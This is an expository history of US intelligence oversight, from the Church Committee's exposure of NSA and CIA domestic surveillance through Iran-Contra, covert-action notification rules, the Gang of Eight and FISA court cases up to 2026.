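The NSA's largest program, SHAMROCK, began in 1945 under a predecessor agency, according to Robarge, though the Church Committee dated it from 1947. Three telegraph companies secretly handed over copies of telegrams entering, leaving or crossing the United States. At the program's peak, the NSA collected 150,000 messages a month without warrants. The agency ended the program in May 1975 because the telegrams had become less useful and the Senate's investigation had made exposure more likely.

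Under a related program, MINARET, the NSA searched intercepted messages for names on a watch list. The list began in 1962 to track travel to Cuba, and from 1967 the NSA added protesters and suspected radicals. The list eventually covered nearly 6,000 foreigners and about 1,700 organisations and US citizens, and the agency issued more than 3,900 reports on the Americans before stopping in 1973. The NSA's watch-list files included Church and two other members of his committee, Howard Baker and Walter Mondale. No congressional committee appears to have known about either program before 1975, and the agency hid its interception of Americans' messages from Nixon too.

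Church discussed this technology on the television program Meet the Press in August 1975, without naming the NSA. He said the United States needed to monitor messages abroad, but that the government could turn the same equipment on Americans at any time. If a dictator took power, he warned, "there would be no way to fight back", because the government could learn of any attempt to organise resistance, however private. Most of the committee's work concerned what officials had already done, but this warning was about a capability that a future government would inherit, whatever its builders intended. A state that held a powerful AI system in secret would raise the same worry.

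CHAOS, the CIA program that Hersh had exposed, began in 1967, when President Johnson became convinced that foreign governments were behind the antiwar movement. The CIA reported within months that it had found no significant foreign support, but Johnson and then Nixon pressed it to keep looking. By 1973 it had indexed some 300,000 names and opened files on about 7,200 Americans.

The committee's report on assassinations covered plots against Fidel Castro of Cuba, Patrice Lumumba of Congo, Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic and Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam, and the killing of the Chilean general René Schneider. These cases ran from 1960 to 1970. The public learned of them partly because Ford hinted at them in early 1975. Nedzi probably knew something already, because the Family Jewels described how the CIA had used a gangster, Johnny Roselli, in a plot to kill Castro.

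Church had at first called the CIA a "rogue elephant", but both he and Pike later concluded that the agency had mostly acted under presidential authority, though that authority was sometimes vague. Supervision within the executive branch will not stop abuses that presidents want. The committee also criticized Congress, writing that legislators did not always know what the agencies were doing, but "they could have asked". Senator Philip Hart admitted during the hearings that his children had told him for years what the FBI was doing, and that he had assured them they were wrong.

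### Did the inquiry damage intelligence?

Critics attacked the investigation while it was under way. Some called it a vehicle for Church's presidential campaign, which he announced in March 1976. Others thought that two simultaneous public inquiries were ruining the agencies' security and credibility. Colby testified that the "almost hysterical excitement" over any story about the CIA had raised doubts about whether the country could run secret operations. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, after his name had appeared in public, and opinion began to turn against the investigation. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Post Watergate Intelligence Investigations* notes that the committees had not leaked his name. In the 1980 election, which he lost, Church still faced the charge that he had betrayed agents, although his committee had never received their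 names. After September 11, 2001, critics revived the argument, blaming the reforms for weakening the CIA's ability to recruit spies.

The inquiry had real drawbacks, since by about 1977 the CIA had a smaller budget and tighter limits on its operations. The best defense of the committee is that much of the work it wanted to stop had achieved very little. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, yet prosecutors had not charged anyone since 1957 under the main laws used to justify them. The GAO estimated that only 1.3 percent of some 17,500 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. The FBI objected that these figures left out its investigations of groups, and it could point to informants who had helped prevent bombings. But the Church Committee proposed to keep investigations of terrorists and foreign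 spies. The CIA's own reviews in the 1960s had found that opening mail produced too little to justify the effort.

This answers the critics fairly well on domestic spying, but not on operations abroad. A foreign official who decided in 1976 that the CIA could no longer keep his name secret would not appear in the GAO's figures, and outsiders have no good way to estimate how many such officials there were.

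### What became law

The committee made 183 recommendations, 96 of them in the volume on domestic spying. Above all, it wanted Congress to pass a charter, a law setting out what each agency could and could not do. It also wanted the FBI alone to handle domestic security, and to investigate conduct rather than opinions. Agents would need a judge's warrant to wiretap people, open their mail or break into their homes, and victims would be able to sue.

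Congress created new overseers more readily than it passed new rules. It set up the permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, and in 1978 it passed the surveillance law that established the FISA court. The Senate Intelligence Committee worked with the executive branch on a charter for the agencies, but Congress never enacted a comprehensive one. The committees therefore had to judge the agencies without the detailed legal standard Church had wanted.

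Presidents filled part of the gap with executive orders. In February 1976 Ford banned political assassination and restricted what the CIA and the NSA could collect on Americans. His order exempted the FBI, for which Attorney General Edward Levi wrote separate guidelines. Church objected that any later president could change such an order by issuing another. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford's order with a stricter one in 1978, and Ronald Reagan revoked Carter's in 1981, though he kept the ban on assassination.

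## 1976 to 1991: the permanent committees, the Gang of Eight and the Iran-Contra affair

The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee on May 19, 1976, by a vote of 72 to 22, a few weeks after the Church Committee published its final report. Senators had turned down similar proposals for two decades, often to protect the committees that already dealt with the CIA. Kaiser (1978), in *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, recounts how Richard Russell defeated one such proposal in 1966. Russell objected that the subject belonged to his own Armed Services Committee, and the Senate upheld him by 61 votes to 28 without voting on the proposal itself. In February 1976 President Ford asked for a single joint committee of both chambers. Congress chose separate committees, and the House created its own on July 14, 1977.

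### The committees' powers

Both chambers drew members from several existing committees so that no single group could control oversight of the CIA. The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* gives eight of the Senate committee's fifteen seats to members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, split evenly between the parties. The majority party may have only one more member than the minority. The minority leader picks the vice chairman, who runs the committee when the chairman is away. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 658* (1977) set up a committee of thirteen with at least one member from each of the corresponding House committees, but fixed no party balance.

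Members could serve up to eight years on the Senate committee and six on the House committee. Rotation was supposed to stop them from growing as close to the agencies as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had grown to the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made members leave at about the time they had learned the subject. The Senate abolished its limit in 2004.

The committees can hire their own staff, question witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. In the Senate, the committee decides on its employees' clearances after consulting the director of national intelligence, so the executive branch doesn't alone decide who works there. Since 2004, each senator on the committee has also chosen one employee, who normally has the same access to secrets as the committee's own staff. The vice chairman controls at least 40 percent of the money for staff. A minority senator can therefore get expert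 help even if the chairman objects.

Select committees usually investigate and leave legislation to others, but the intelligence committees also write the bills that authorise the agencies' budgets. Each committee's founding resolution bars its chamber from voting money for the CIA or the NSA, except in stopgap spending bills, unless the chamber has passed an authorising bill in the same year or the year before. A later law, printed with the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, is stricter and generally limits agencies to spending on intelligence activities that Congress specifically authorised. They may never spend money on an activity for which Congress refused funds.

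The Senate's 1976 resolution expressed only "the sense of the Senate" that agencies should keep its intelligence committee fully and currently informed, and added that they could start an operation without reporting it first. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had been legally required to keep its oversight committee informed since 1946. In January 1978 President Carter ordered the intelligence agencies to report to both the House and Senate intelligence committees, including on significant activities they were planning, but a later president could have cancelled his order. Congress made reporting a legal requirement in 1980.

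### Publishing a secret over the president's objection

The Senate committee can also vote to publish secrets, which could in principle let the public check its work. Any member can request a vote, and the committee must meet to hold it within five days. If a majority favors publication and the executive branch wants the information kept secret, the committee informs the two party leaders and then the president, who has five days to object. His objection must be personal and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the country outweighs any public interest in disclosure.

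After an objection, the committee or the two leaders together may take the question to the full Senate. Senators debate it behind closed doors, then vote in open session without revealing what the vote is about. They may publish all or part of the information, refuse, or return the decision to the committee. The House has a similar procedure.

Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that nobody had used the Senate's procedure for releasing classified information in nearly forty years, and there is no sign that anyone has since. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) suggests that its elaborate steps may be part of the reason. Another reason is probably that a senator needs a majority of her committee to start the process, and risks expulsion from the Senate if she publishes the secret alone.

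The House committee used its version in 2018 to release a Republican memo criticising FBI surveillance, but President Trump also wanted the memo published. In fifty years, neither chamber has used these rules to overrule a president. The possibility may give the committees some leverage when they bargain over what to declassify, but officials have little reason to fear it.

Congress has found it easier to pass laws calling for declassification. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) cites a law for fiscal 2022 that directed the director of national intelligence to declassify information about the September 11 attacks "appropriately", which left the executive branch to decide what was appropriate.

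### From eight committees to eight people

The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, which first required presidential findings for covert action, had two provisions that caused trouble later. It required the president to report CIA operations "in a timely fashion", without saying whether this meant before or after they began. It also required reports to every "appropriate" committee, including those handling foreign affairs. After 1977 there were eight such committees, and the CIA complained that so many people could not keep a secret.

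A failed rescue mission in Iran in 1980 pushed Congress to decide who should hear about sensitive operations. That April, President Carter sent the military to rescue the American hostages in Tehran without first informing the intelligence committees, because he feared a leak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, most members reportedly understood his decision. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, worried that it showed distrust and suggested that future presidents could inform a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

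The law that Congress passed that autumn cut the number of committees receiving these reports to two and made advance notice the normal rule. It also created the Gang of Eight by letting the president, in exceptional cases, limit advance notice to the four party leaders and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. This group always has four members from each party. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision making clear that Congress had no power to approve or reject a particular operation.

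The sponsors expected presidents to use the exception rarely. They also expected the eight to decide when to tell the other committee members about an operation, and Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, said the committees would write procedures for this. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could find no such procedures in either committee's rules. Members said that where procedures did exist, the executive branch had insisted on them. Congress had meant its leaders to control how long they kept a secret to themselves, but in practice it left most of that control to the president.

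### Iran-Contra

The new system's first major test began in Nicaragua, where the CIA was supporting the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. Both intelligence committees knew about the program, and many members disliked it. In 1982 Congress passed an amendment by Edward Boland, the chairman of the House committee, that barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. Early in 1984 the agency helped mine Nicaragua's harbours. CIA director William Casey had mentioned the mining to the Senate committee so briefly that most members missed it, and the committee's Republican chairman, Barry Goldwater, sent him a furious letter. That October, Congress barred every agency involved in intelligence from supporting the contras' war.

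Up to this point oversight had worked more or less as intended, though not very smoothly. The committees learned about a secret program, objected to it, and got Congress to cut off the money. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, then raised other money for the contras from foreign governments and private donors. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, organised the supply of weapons.

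Newspapers began reporting on North in 1985, and the House committee, then led by Lee Hamilton, asked the White House about the stories. The national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured Hamilton in writing that his staff had not broken the law. In August 1986 committee members questioned North, accepted his denials, and dropped the matter. North later admitted that he had misled them. The committee could have subpoenaed documents, but it relied on the word of the people under suspicion. The Church Committee had warned ten years earlier that briefings by senior officials were no substitute for an agency's own papers.

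Meanwhile, officials were secretly selling missiles to Iran, hoping Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. In November 1985 the CIA helped move a shipment without a finding. The agency's lawyers then drafted a retroactive finding, which President Reagan signed in December. On January 17, 1986 he signed another, in which he authorised more sales and instructed Casey not to report them to Congress.

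Neither the committees nor the eight leaders heard about the sales for almost ten months. On November 3, 1986, the Beirut magazine *Ash-Shiraa* reported that McFarlane had secretly visited Tehran and that the United States had been sending Iran arms. Three weeks later, Attorney General Edwin Meese announced that some of the profits had gone to the contras.

Reagan's decision not to tell the Gang of Eight about the arms sales to Iran undermined the main argument for the group. Bayh had hoped that presidents who would not trust two whole committees would trust eight leaders. The sales contradicted the administration's public policy of refusing to arm Iran, and congressional leaders would probably have objected. That explains Reagan's decision better than the danger of leaks does, because Israeli officials, arms dealers and members of the Iranian government all knew about the sales.

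The 1980 law required the president to inform Congress "in a timely fashion" when he had given no advance notice of an operation, and the administration's legal defense rested on that phrase. In December 1986 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the phrase left the timing almost entirely to the president. On this reading, he could comply by telling Congress about an operation once secrecy no longer mattered, when Congress could no longer do anything about it.

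The House and the Senate investigated together in 1987, with televised hearings and access to the White House documents that Hamilton's committee had lacked. But Congress gave immunity to North and John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, so that they would testify, and an appeals court later overturned their convictions because that testimony might have affected their trials.

### What Congress changed

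Congress decided that the CIA had been unwilling to examine its own conduct before the Iran-Contra affair. In 1989 it gave the agency an independent inspector general, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The inspector general must keep the intelligence committees informed of serious problems, which gives them a source inside the CIA other than its director.

A broader law followed in August 1991, after President George H. W. Bush had vetoed an earlier version. Much of it seems to respond to what went wrong in 1985 and 1986. A finding must be in writing, and it cannot approve something that has already happened. It must name every government entity with a significant part in the operation, which leaves less room to argue that White House staff are exempt. It must also state whether outsiders, such as foreign governments or private donors, will pay for the operation or carry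 it out. It cannot authorise breaking any law, which would include violating a spending ban like Boland's.

The 1991 law did not set a deadline for late notice. After the scandal the Senate passed a bill that would have required notice within 48 hours of a finding, but the House never voted on it. In 1989 Bush wrote to the Senate committee that in the rare cases where he gave no advance notice, he expected to inform Congress within a few days. He added that he might rely on his constitutional powers to wait longer. Congress accepted this and left "in a timely fashion" in the law, where it remains.

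### How a covert action reaches Congress today

Suppose a president wants the CIA to sabotage another country's missile factory and hide the American role. Under the U.S. Code, he must first decide that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and record this in a signed finding. If there is no time to write one, somebody must record his decision when he makes it and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. That deadline applies only to the written finding, though *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats it as a deadline for telling Congress.

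Normally the president sends the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the sabotage begins. The committees may ask for any related document the government holds, including the legal reasoning behind the operation. The CIA can usually start with money from a contingency reserve that Congress tops up each year, so it does not have to wait for a vote. If the plan later changes significantly, for example because the CIA now expects deaths, the president must report the change too.

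The president may report the finding only to the Gang of Eight if he decides that limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". He must give the eight his reasons in writing, and he must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. Congress added these requirements in 2010, after the House committee tried to take the decision about restricted briefings away from the president, and the Obama administration threatened a veto.

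The same law added a review after 180 days. If the president gave the eight his reasons on March 1, then by August 28 he must either show the finding to every member of both committees or send the eight a new statement explaining why he still cannot. He can keep sending new statements every 180 days for as long as he likes, and nobody outside the executive branch has to agree with his reasons. Patell and Guest warn that such exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. That is true for most members of the two committees, but under this exception the eight know about the operation from the start.

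Under the late notice rule, a president who informs nobody in advance must "fully inform" both committees in a timely fashion and explain why he gave no prior notice. The Congressional Research Service points out that this seems to mean a president who bypasses the Gang of Eight cannot later inform only those eight members. The rule therefore gives him some incentive to brief the leaders early, although that incentive is weak when he can decide for himself what counts as timely.

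### What the eight can do with what they learn

A leader who hears about the sabotage plan has very little help in judging it. Critics of these briefings say that members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the briefing with colleagues on the committee. The law on covert action contains none of these restrictions, which seem to have come from practice and from the executive branch's demands. They matter a great deal for a technical program, because a member has trouble comparing this month's briefing with last month's without notes, and has to spot the weak points herself if she can't consult her staff.

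The eight cannot veto an operation, but a president would have to think carefully before going ahead with one that leaders of both parties opposed, because they would be free to criticise it if it failed and became public. The eight can also try to stop Congress from refilling the contingency reserve, but they would need to persuade other committee members, who may know almost nothing about the operation.

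Supporters of the arrangement think direct access to the president makes up for much of this, and for a short, dangerous mission they are probably right. A full committee would have little to study in an operation that is over in a week. Their argument is much weaker for a program that runs for years, and the 180-day rule allows the same restricted briefings to continue throughout.

Restricted briefings have also spread beyond covert action. The legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence, so the Gang of Eight exception does not apply to them. By custom, agencies sometimes tell only the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee about a sensitive collection program. No law or committee rule provides for these "Gang of Four" briefings, though the committees have reportedly accepted them. Briefings to small groups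 became much more controversial after 2001.

### Military operations and the other reporting clocks

A president doesn't have to follow the rules on covert action if the operation counts as a "traditional military activity", a term the law doesn't define. A 1991 congressional report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), describes such activities as operations under a US military commander that are connected to actual or expected fighting. The American role in the overall operation must be apparent or due to be publicly acknowledged, but individual parts can stay secret. If soldiers sabotage the missile factory as part of a planned war, the president may not need a finding.

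Some help for the military still requires a presidential finding. Recruiting foreigners for a possible war, or secretly influencing public opinion in their country, goes beyond "routine support" and counts as covert action. But the boundary is hard to enforce. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon labelled secret intelligence gathering as preparation for future operations even when it had only the "slightest nexus" to a war that might never happen. The committee argued that these activities often escaped the intelligence committees' scrutiny, and that the defense committees could not be expected to oversee them.

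The defense committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, and they receive most reports on secret military operations. Some of their members also sit on the intelligence committees, but this only partly closes the gap. A member who hears about an operation in a defense committee may not be able to bring the file, or the staff who have read it, to the intelligence committee. The intelligence committees should also hear of a covert action before it happens, while the defense committees often learn of a military operation afterwards.

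Congress widened the military exception in 2018. Pentagon officials had struggled to get approval for secret cyber operations because other parts of the government suspected these were really covert actions. Congress declared that clandestine military activities in cyberspace are traditional military activities, so they no longer need findings, but the Pentagon must cover them in a quarterly briefing to the defense committees.

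The Pentagon must report an operation to kill or capture a particular person within 48 hours, a limit Congress added in 2016, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016). Malik and colleagues contrast this with the rule for cyber operations, under which a single briefing covers three months of operations.

The contrast is real but smaller than Malik and colleagues suggest. The U.S. Congress also requires notice of "sensitive" military cyber operations within 48 hours. These operations target a terrorist group or country that the United States is not openly fighting, and carry at least a medium risk of, for example, unintended damage or political retaliation. A separate rule sets the same deadline when the military uses an approved cyber weapon. The quarterly briefing is therefore the main report only for operations that fall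 outside both rules. But military planners estimate the risk themselves, and an operation they rate as low-risk may turn out otherwise. Malik and colleagues are also right that the same AI-driven attack would go to different committees depending on whether the military or an intelligence agency ran it.

| Secret activity | Who in Congress should learn of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Before it starts; otherwise "in a timely fashion" |
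| Other significant intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days of the agency's decision to report it |
| Military operation to kill or capture a particular person | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Other offensive military cyber operation | Defense committees | Every quarter |
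| Compartmented intelligence program | Intelligence and Appropriations committees, and the four party leaders | Before its creation, then at least every six months |

The 14-day limit for reporting other intelligence activities is weaker than it looks, because the agency itself decides whether an activity is significant enough to report. The 14 days start only when the agency has made that decision, so it doesn't miss the deadline if it never decides.

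The Pentagon reports to Congress on its compartmented programs, called special access programs, under separate rules. The secretary of defense can "waive" some of this reporting for the most sensitive programs. According to Patell and Guest, the Pentagon may then share the information with only four people on each of the defense and intelligence committees: the chairman, the senior minority member, the staff director and a security manager. This isolates legislators less than a Gang of Eight briefing does, because at least one senior staff member is present to help them.

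Congress has required more disclosure about the intelligence agencies' own compartments. The U.S. Code's *Congressional Oversight of Controlled Access Programs*, in the version published in April 2026, requires the director of national intelligence to brief Congress on every such program at least twice a year, and whenever an entitled committee or party leader asks. An agency must notify Congress before it creates a compartment and list each year the compartments it has opened or closed. It may not spend money from the main intelligence budget on a compartment created since December 2024 until it has given that notice.

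With these notices, Congress should at least know which compartments exist. The rules also require notice before an agency moves a capability into a Pentagon special access program, unless the agency has to act quickly against a foreign spy or keep access during a reorganisation. But they cover only programs that the intelligence agencies run under their own secrecy rules, not those that start and stay in the Pentagon as special access programs.

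## 1978 to 2026: how the FISA court works and what it has caught

The government generally needs approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it wiretaps anyone in the United States for intelligence purposes. This gives the court's judges more power over secret surveillance than the Gang of Eight, who can hear about a secret operation but cannot veto it. Congress created the court in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), two years after the Church Committee urged Congress to require agents to get a judge's warrant.

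### From an agent's request to a judge's order

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that an engineer in Chicago is passing designs to a foreign spy service and wants to read her email. He writes up his evidence, and Justice Department lawyers turn it into an application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must describe the target, give the facts under oath, state what information the government wants and how long it wants to collect it, and propose rules limiting what the FBI keeps about Americans. The attorney general or a top deputy must approve it.

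The Justice Department sends the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers read the draft and raise questions, and the department may add facts, narrow its request or withdraw it. If it goes ahead, it files a signed final version, and a single judge rules on it.

The judge needs probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in the stated facts, to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that she uses or is about to use the email account. In an ordinary criminal case, a judge would instead ask whether a wiretap was likely to produce evidence of a crime. The two standards overlap for Americans, because the law generally treats them as foreign agents only if their activities may involve a crime, and never solely because of what they say or write.

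An order against the engineer would last up to 90 days, and the department could apply to renew it. In an emergency the attorney general can start the surveillance first and apply within seven days.

### The judges and the missing opponent

The chief justice of the United States picks the court's eleven judges from among the federal district judges, and nobody has to confirm the choice. They serve seven years and keep their ordinary caseloads. Because they already hold their judgeships for life, the agencies have little to offer or threaten them with, and they are more independent in that respect than most overseers of secret work. Critics object that one person chooses them all. Every chief justice since 1978 has been a conservative, and Republican presidents had appointed eight of the eleven judges sitting in mid-2024 to their district courts.

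FISA court judges normally hear only from the government. Police also get ordinary search warrants without the suspect present, but if prosecutors charge the suspect, his lawyer can read the warrant application and challenge it. Most targets of FISA surveillance never face trial, and when they do, judges have almost never let their lawyers see the application. An official who writes a careless application can therefore expect that nobody with a reason to look for mistakes will read it.

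Appeals also favor the government. It can appeal a refused application to a three-judge Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court, while a target cannot appeal an order she doesn't know about. The first appeal came only in 2002, after the government had admitted to the court that some 75 applications contained errors and the judges had restricted how closely intelligence agents could work with prosecutors. The Court of Review lifted the restrictions after a hearing at which only government lawyers spoke.

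Companies that receive surveillance orders can challenge them, as Yahoo did in 2007. It lost, and could not reveal until 2013 that it had been the challenger. Since 2015 the court has also had to appoint an outside adviser, known as an amicus curiae, in cases that raise a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. These advisers, usually lawyers with clearances, can argue for privacy or explain technology. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven such appointments and 352 applications to the court in 2024.

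### Is the court a rubber stamp?

From 1979 to 2012 the court approved 33,942 applications and refused 12, or about one in 2,800. Critics took these figures as proof that it approved whatever the government sent. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the figures covered only final applications and left out those that the Justice Department had rewritten or dropped after the court objected. When the court began tracking these changes itself, it found that the department had substantially changed 24.4 percent of applications over three months.

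The official figures for 2025 vary widely depending on which applications are counted. In a letter to Congress, the Justice Department (2026) reported that the court had approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, but had changed the orders in eight. The same letter gives the court administrators' count, which starts from 257 proposed applications and includes physical searches. Judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused part of 15 and refused three outright, which means they changed or refused something in 39 percent of cases.

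Some of those changes may be small. The Administrative Office counts an order as modified whether the judge shortens the surveillance or only adds a reporting requirement. But the count also misses some of the judges' influence, because it leaves out cases in which the court's questions led the department to add facts to its application.

The court has also issued clear refusals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that on January 28, 2025, a judge refused an FBI application involving a classified surveillance technique. The FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor.

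So the court is not a rubber stamp in the sense critics usually mean. Approval rates are a poor guide to the quality of its work, since judges who hear requests for criminal wiretaps also refuse very few. Nor do the rates measure whether the facts in the applications were true. A judge can reject a weak application but may miss a false one, because false facts can make it look strong.

### Section 702: approving rules instead of targets

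By the 2000s many foreigners abroad were using American email companies, which stored their messages in the United States. The government often needed an individual court order to collect those messages there, even if the target had never left Pakistan. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some international communications without going to the court, and newspapers exposed that program in 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 of FISA in 2008.

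Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write yearly certifications, each describing a category of foreign intelligence they want to collect. The court had approved categories for foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and in 2025 it added drug trafficking. The officials attach rules for choosing targets, searching the collected data, and deciding what agencies may keep and share about Americans. A judge checks whether the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, and can approve them for up to a year.

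After that, agency staff choose the targets without asking a judge. A target must be a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence information, but the government need not suspect the person of anything. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. Individual court orders covered 606 targets that year, 49 of them Americans or others with the same legal protection, such as permanent residents.

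The program also collects Americans' messages. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, gives the example of a foreign journalist in London with sources in the British government. The NSA could target him to learn about relations between the two countries, and would collect his emails with an American friend. Agencies call this incidental collection. Once they have the emails, they may search for the friend by name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

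A judge reviewing Section 702 acts roughly like a regulator, approving a system and then having to find out whether people are following it. The Justice Department reviews every NSA targeting decision and reports each breach it identifies to the court. The judge can demand explanations, hold hearings, and restrict or end the program. In February 2025 the court rejected the first version of the drug-trafficking certification because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans explicitly enough, and it approved an amended version in April. The judge could make that useful correction by reading the rules, but breaches of the rules are much harder for her to see.

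### Telephone records, 2006 to 2015

The court's most controversial decision involved Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that almost every American's telephone records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the terrorists' calls within it. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Phone companies handed the records to the NSA every day, and more than a dozen judges renewed the order over the next seven years.

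The judge who first approved the program wrote no opinion explaining this reading of the law, and the court did not produce one until August 2013. A few officials and judges were applying a secret interpretation of a public law, and an ordinary reader of Section 215 would probably not have guessed that it covered records of everyone's calls.

The court allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard, and they told the court. Judge Walton wrote in March that the NSA had violated the rules "so frequently and systemically" that this part of the system had never worked effectively. For about six months he made the agency get the court's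 approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. But he let the daily collection continue, and none of this was made public at the time.

Some senators knew how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, and two of them tried to warn the public. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law. His colleague Mark Udall gave similar warnings. Neither could reveal the interpretation, so listeners could not judge whether they were right.

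At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent Clapper the question a day in advance, and Wyden's staff gave Clapper a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but he did not. Members who knew about the telephone program knew the answer was false, and none of them corrected it in public. Clapper later apologised and said he had been thinking of a different program.

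In June 2013 The Guardian published one of the court's orders to Verizon, from documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had copied. Opponents could now argue against the government's reading of Section 215. A federal trial judge in New York upheld the program that December. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the program lacked a sound legal basis. The board could find no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court overruled the New York judge and held that Section 215 had never authorized the program.

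The next month, Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection, created the outside advisers, and required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2011 despite Wyden's warnings and the record of NSA violations, so the leak seems to have been the deciding factor.

### The 2011 ruling on internet collection

Under Section 702 the NSA also collects messages directly from the cables that carry internet traffic. In May 2011 the government told the court that this collection sometimes picked up whole bundles of messages when only one of them involved a target. The judges had not known this when they approved the program in earlier years.

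Judge John Bates asked how many Americans' messages the bundles contained, so the NSA examined a sample of about 50,000 items by hand. From the results, Bates concluded that the agency might be acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. On October 3, 2011, he found that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA wrote stricter rules, which he approved in November, and later deleted the older data.

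Bates caught a serious legal fault and made a powerful agency fix it within weeks, without any opposing lawyer. But he could do so only because the government had finally described its equipment accurately. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major collection program. His opinion stayed secret until August 2013, after Snowden's disclosures and a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

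### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI got an order to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy. It suspected him of working with Russia. The court renewed the order three times, and a different judge signed each of the four orders.

Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee were the first overseers to attack the applications publicly. Their February 2018 memo accused the FBI of hiding from the court who had paid for some of its evidence. Democrats replied that the FBI had told the court about a probable political motive. The public could not tell which side was right because it had not seen the secret material both sides had read.

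Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, gave a much fuller answer in December 2019, after his staff had interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reviewed over a million documents. They found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The FBI had relied on reports by a former British spy, Christopher Steele, but did not tell the court that Steele's main source had contradicted parts of them. It also left out that the CIA had approved Page as a contact and that he had told the agency about some of his Russian contacts. An FBI lawyer altered an email to state that Page had not been a source, and later pleaded guilty.

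Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he found its explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department then told the court that at least the last two orders had been invalid.

The four judges could not have found these faults by reading more carefully, because the missing facts were in the FBI's files. When Horowitz checked 29 other sworn applications, the FBI could not find its supporting file for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or facts that the file did not support. The department judged nearly all of these errors minor, but the court had no way to check the applications against the evidence.

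### Improper searches and the 2024 law

The FBI also repeatedly broke the rules on searching Section 702 data for Americans. Lawfare reported that the court had found several kinds of violation by October 2019, when the government declassified two opinions. In 2022 the court called the problems "persistent and widespread". According to a Brennan Center explainer that Senator Richard Durbin had printed in the Congressional Record in April 2026, the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches in March 2022. Over several years, FBI staff had searched for protesters of different political views, journalists, members of Congress, a state judge and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

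Justice Department auditors, who check samples of searches, found many of these violations. The court learned of them from the department's reports and ordered changes, but the violations continued for years. From 2018 the law also required the FBI to get the court's permission before reading the results of a small class of searches in criminal cases. By 2024 the FBI had carried out dozens of these searches without ever asking for permission.

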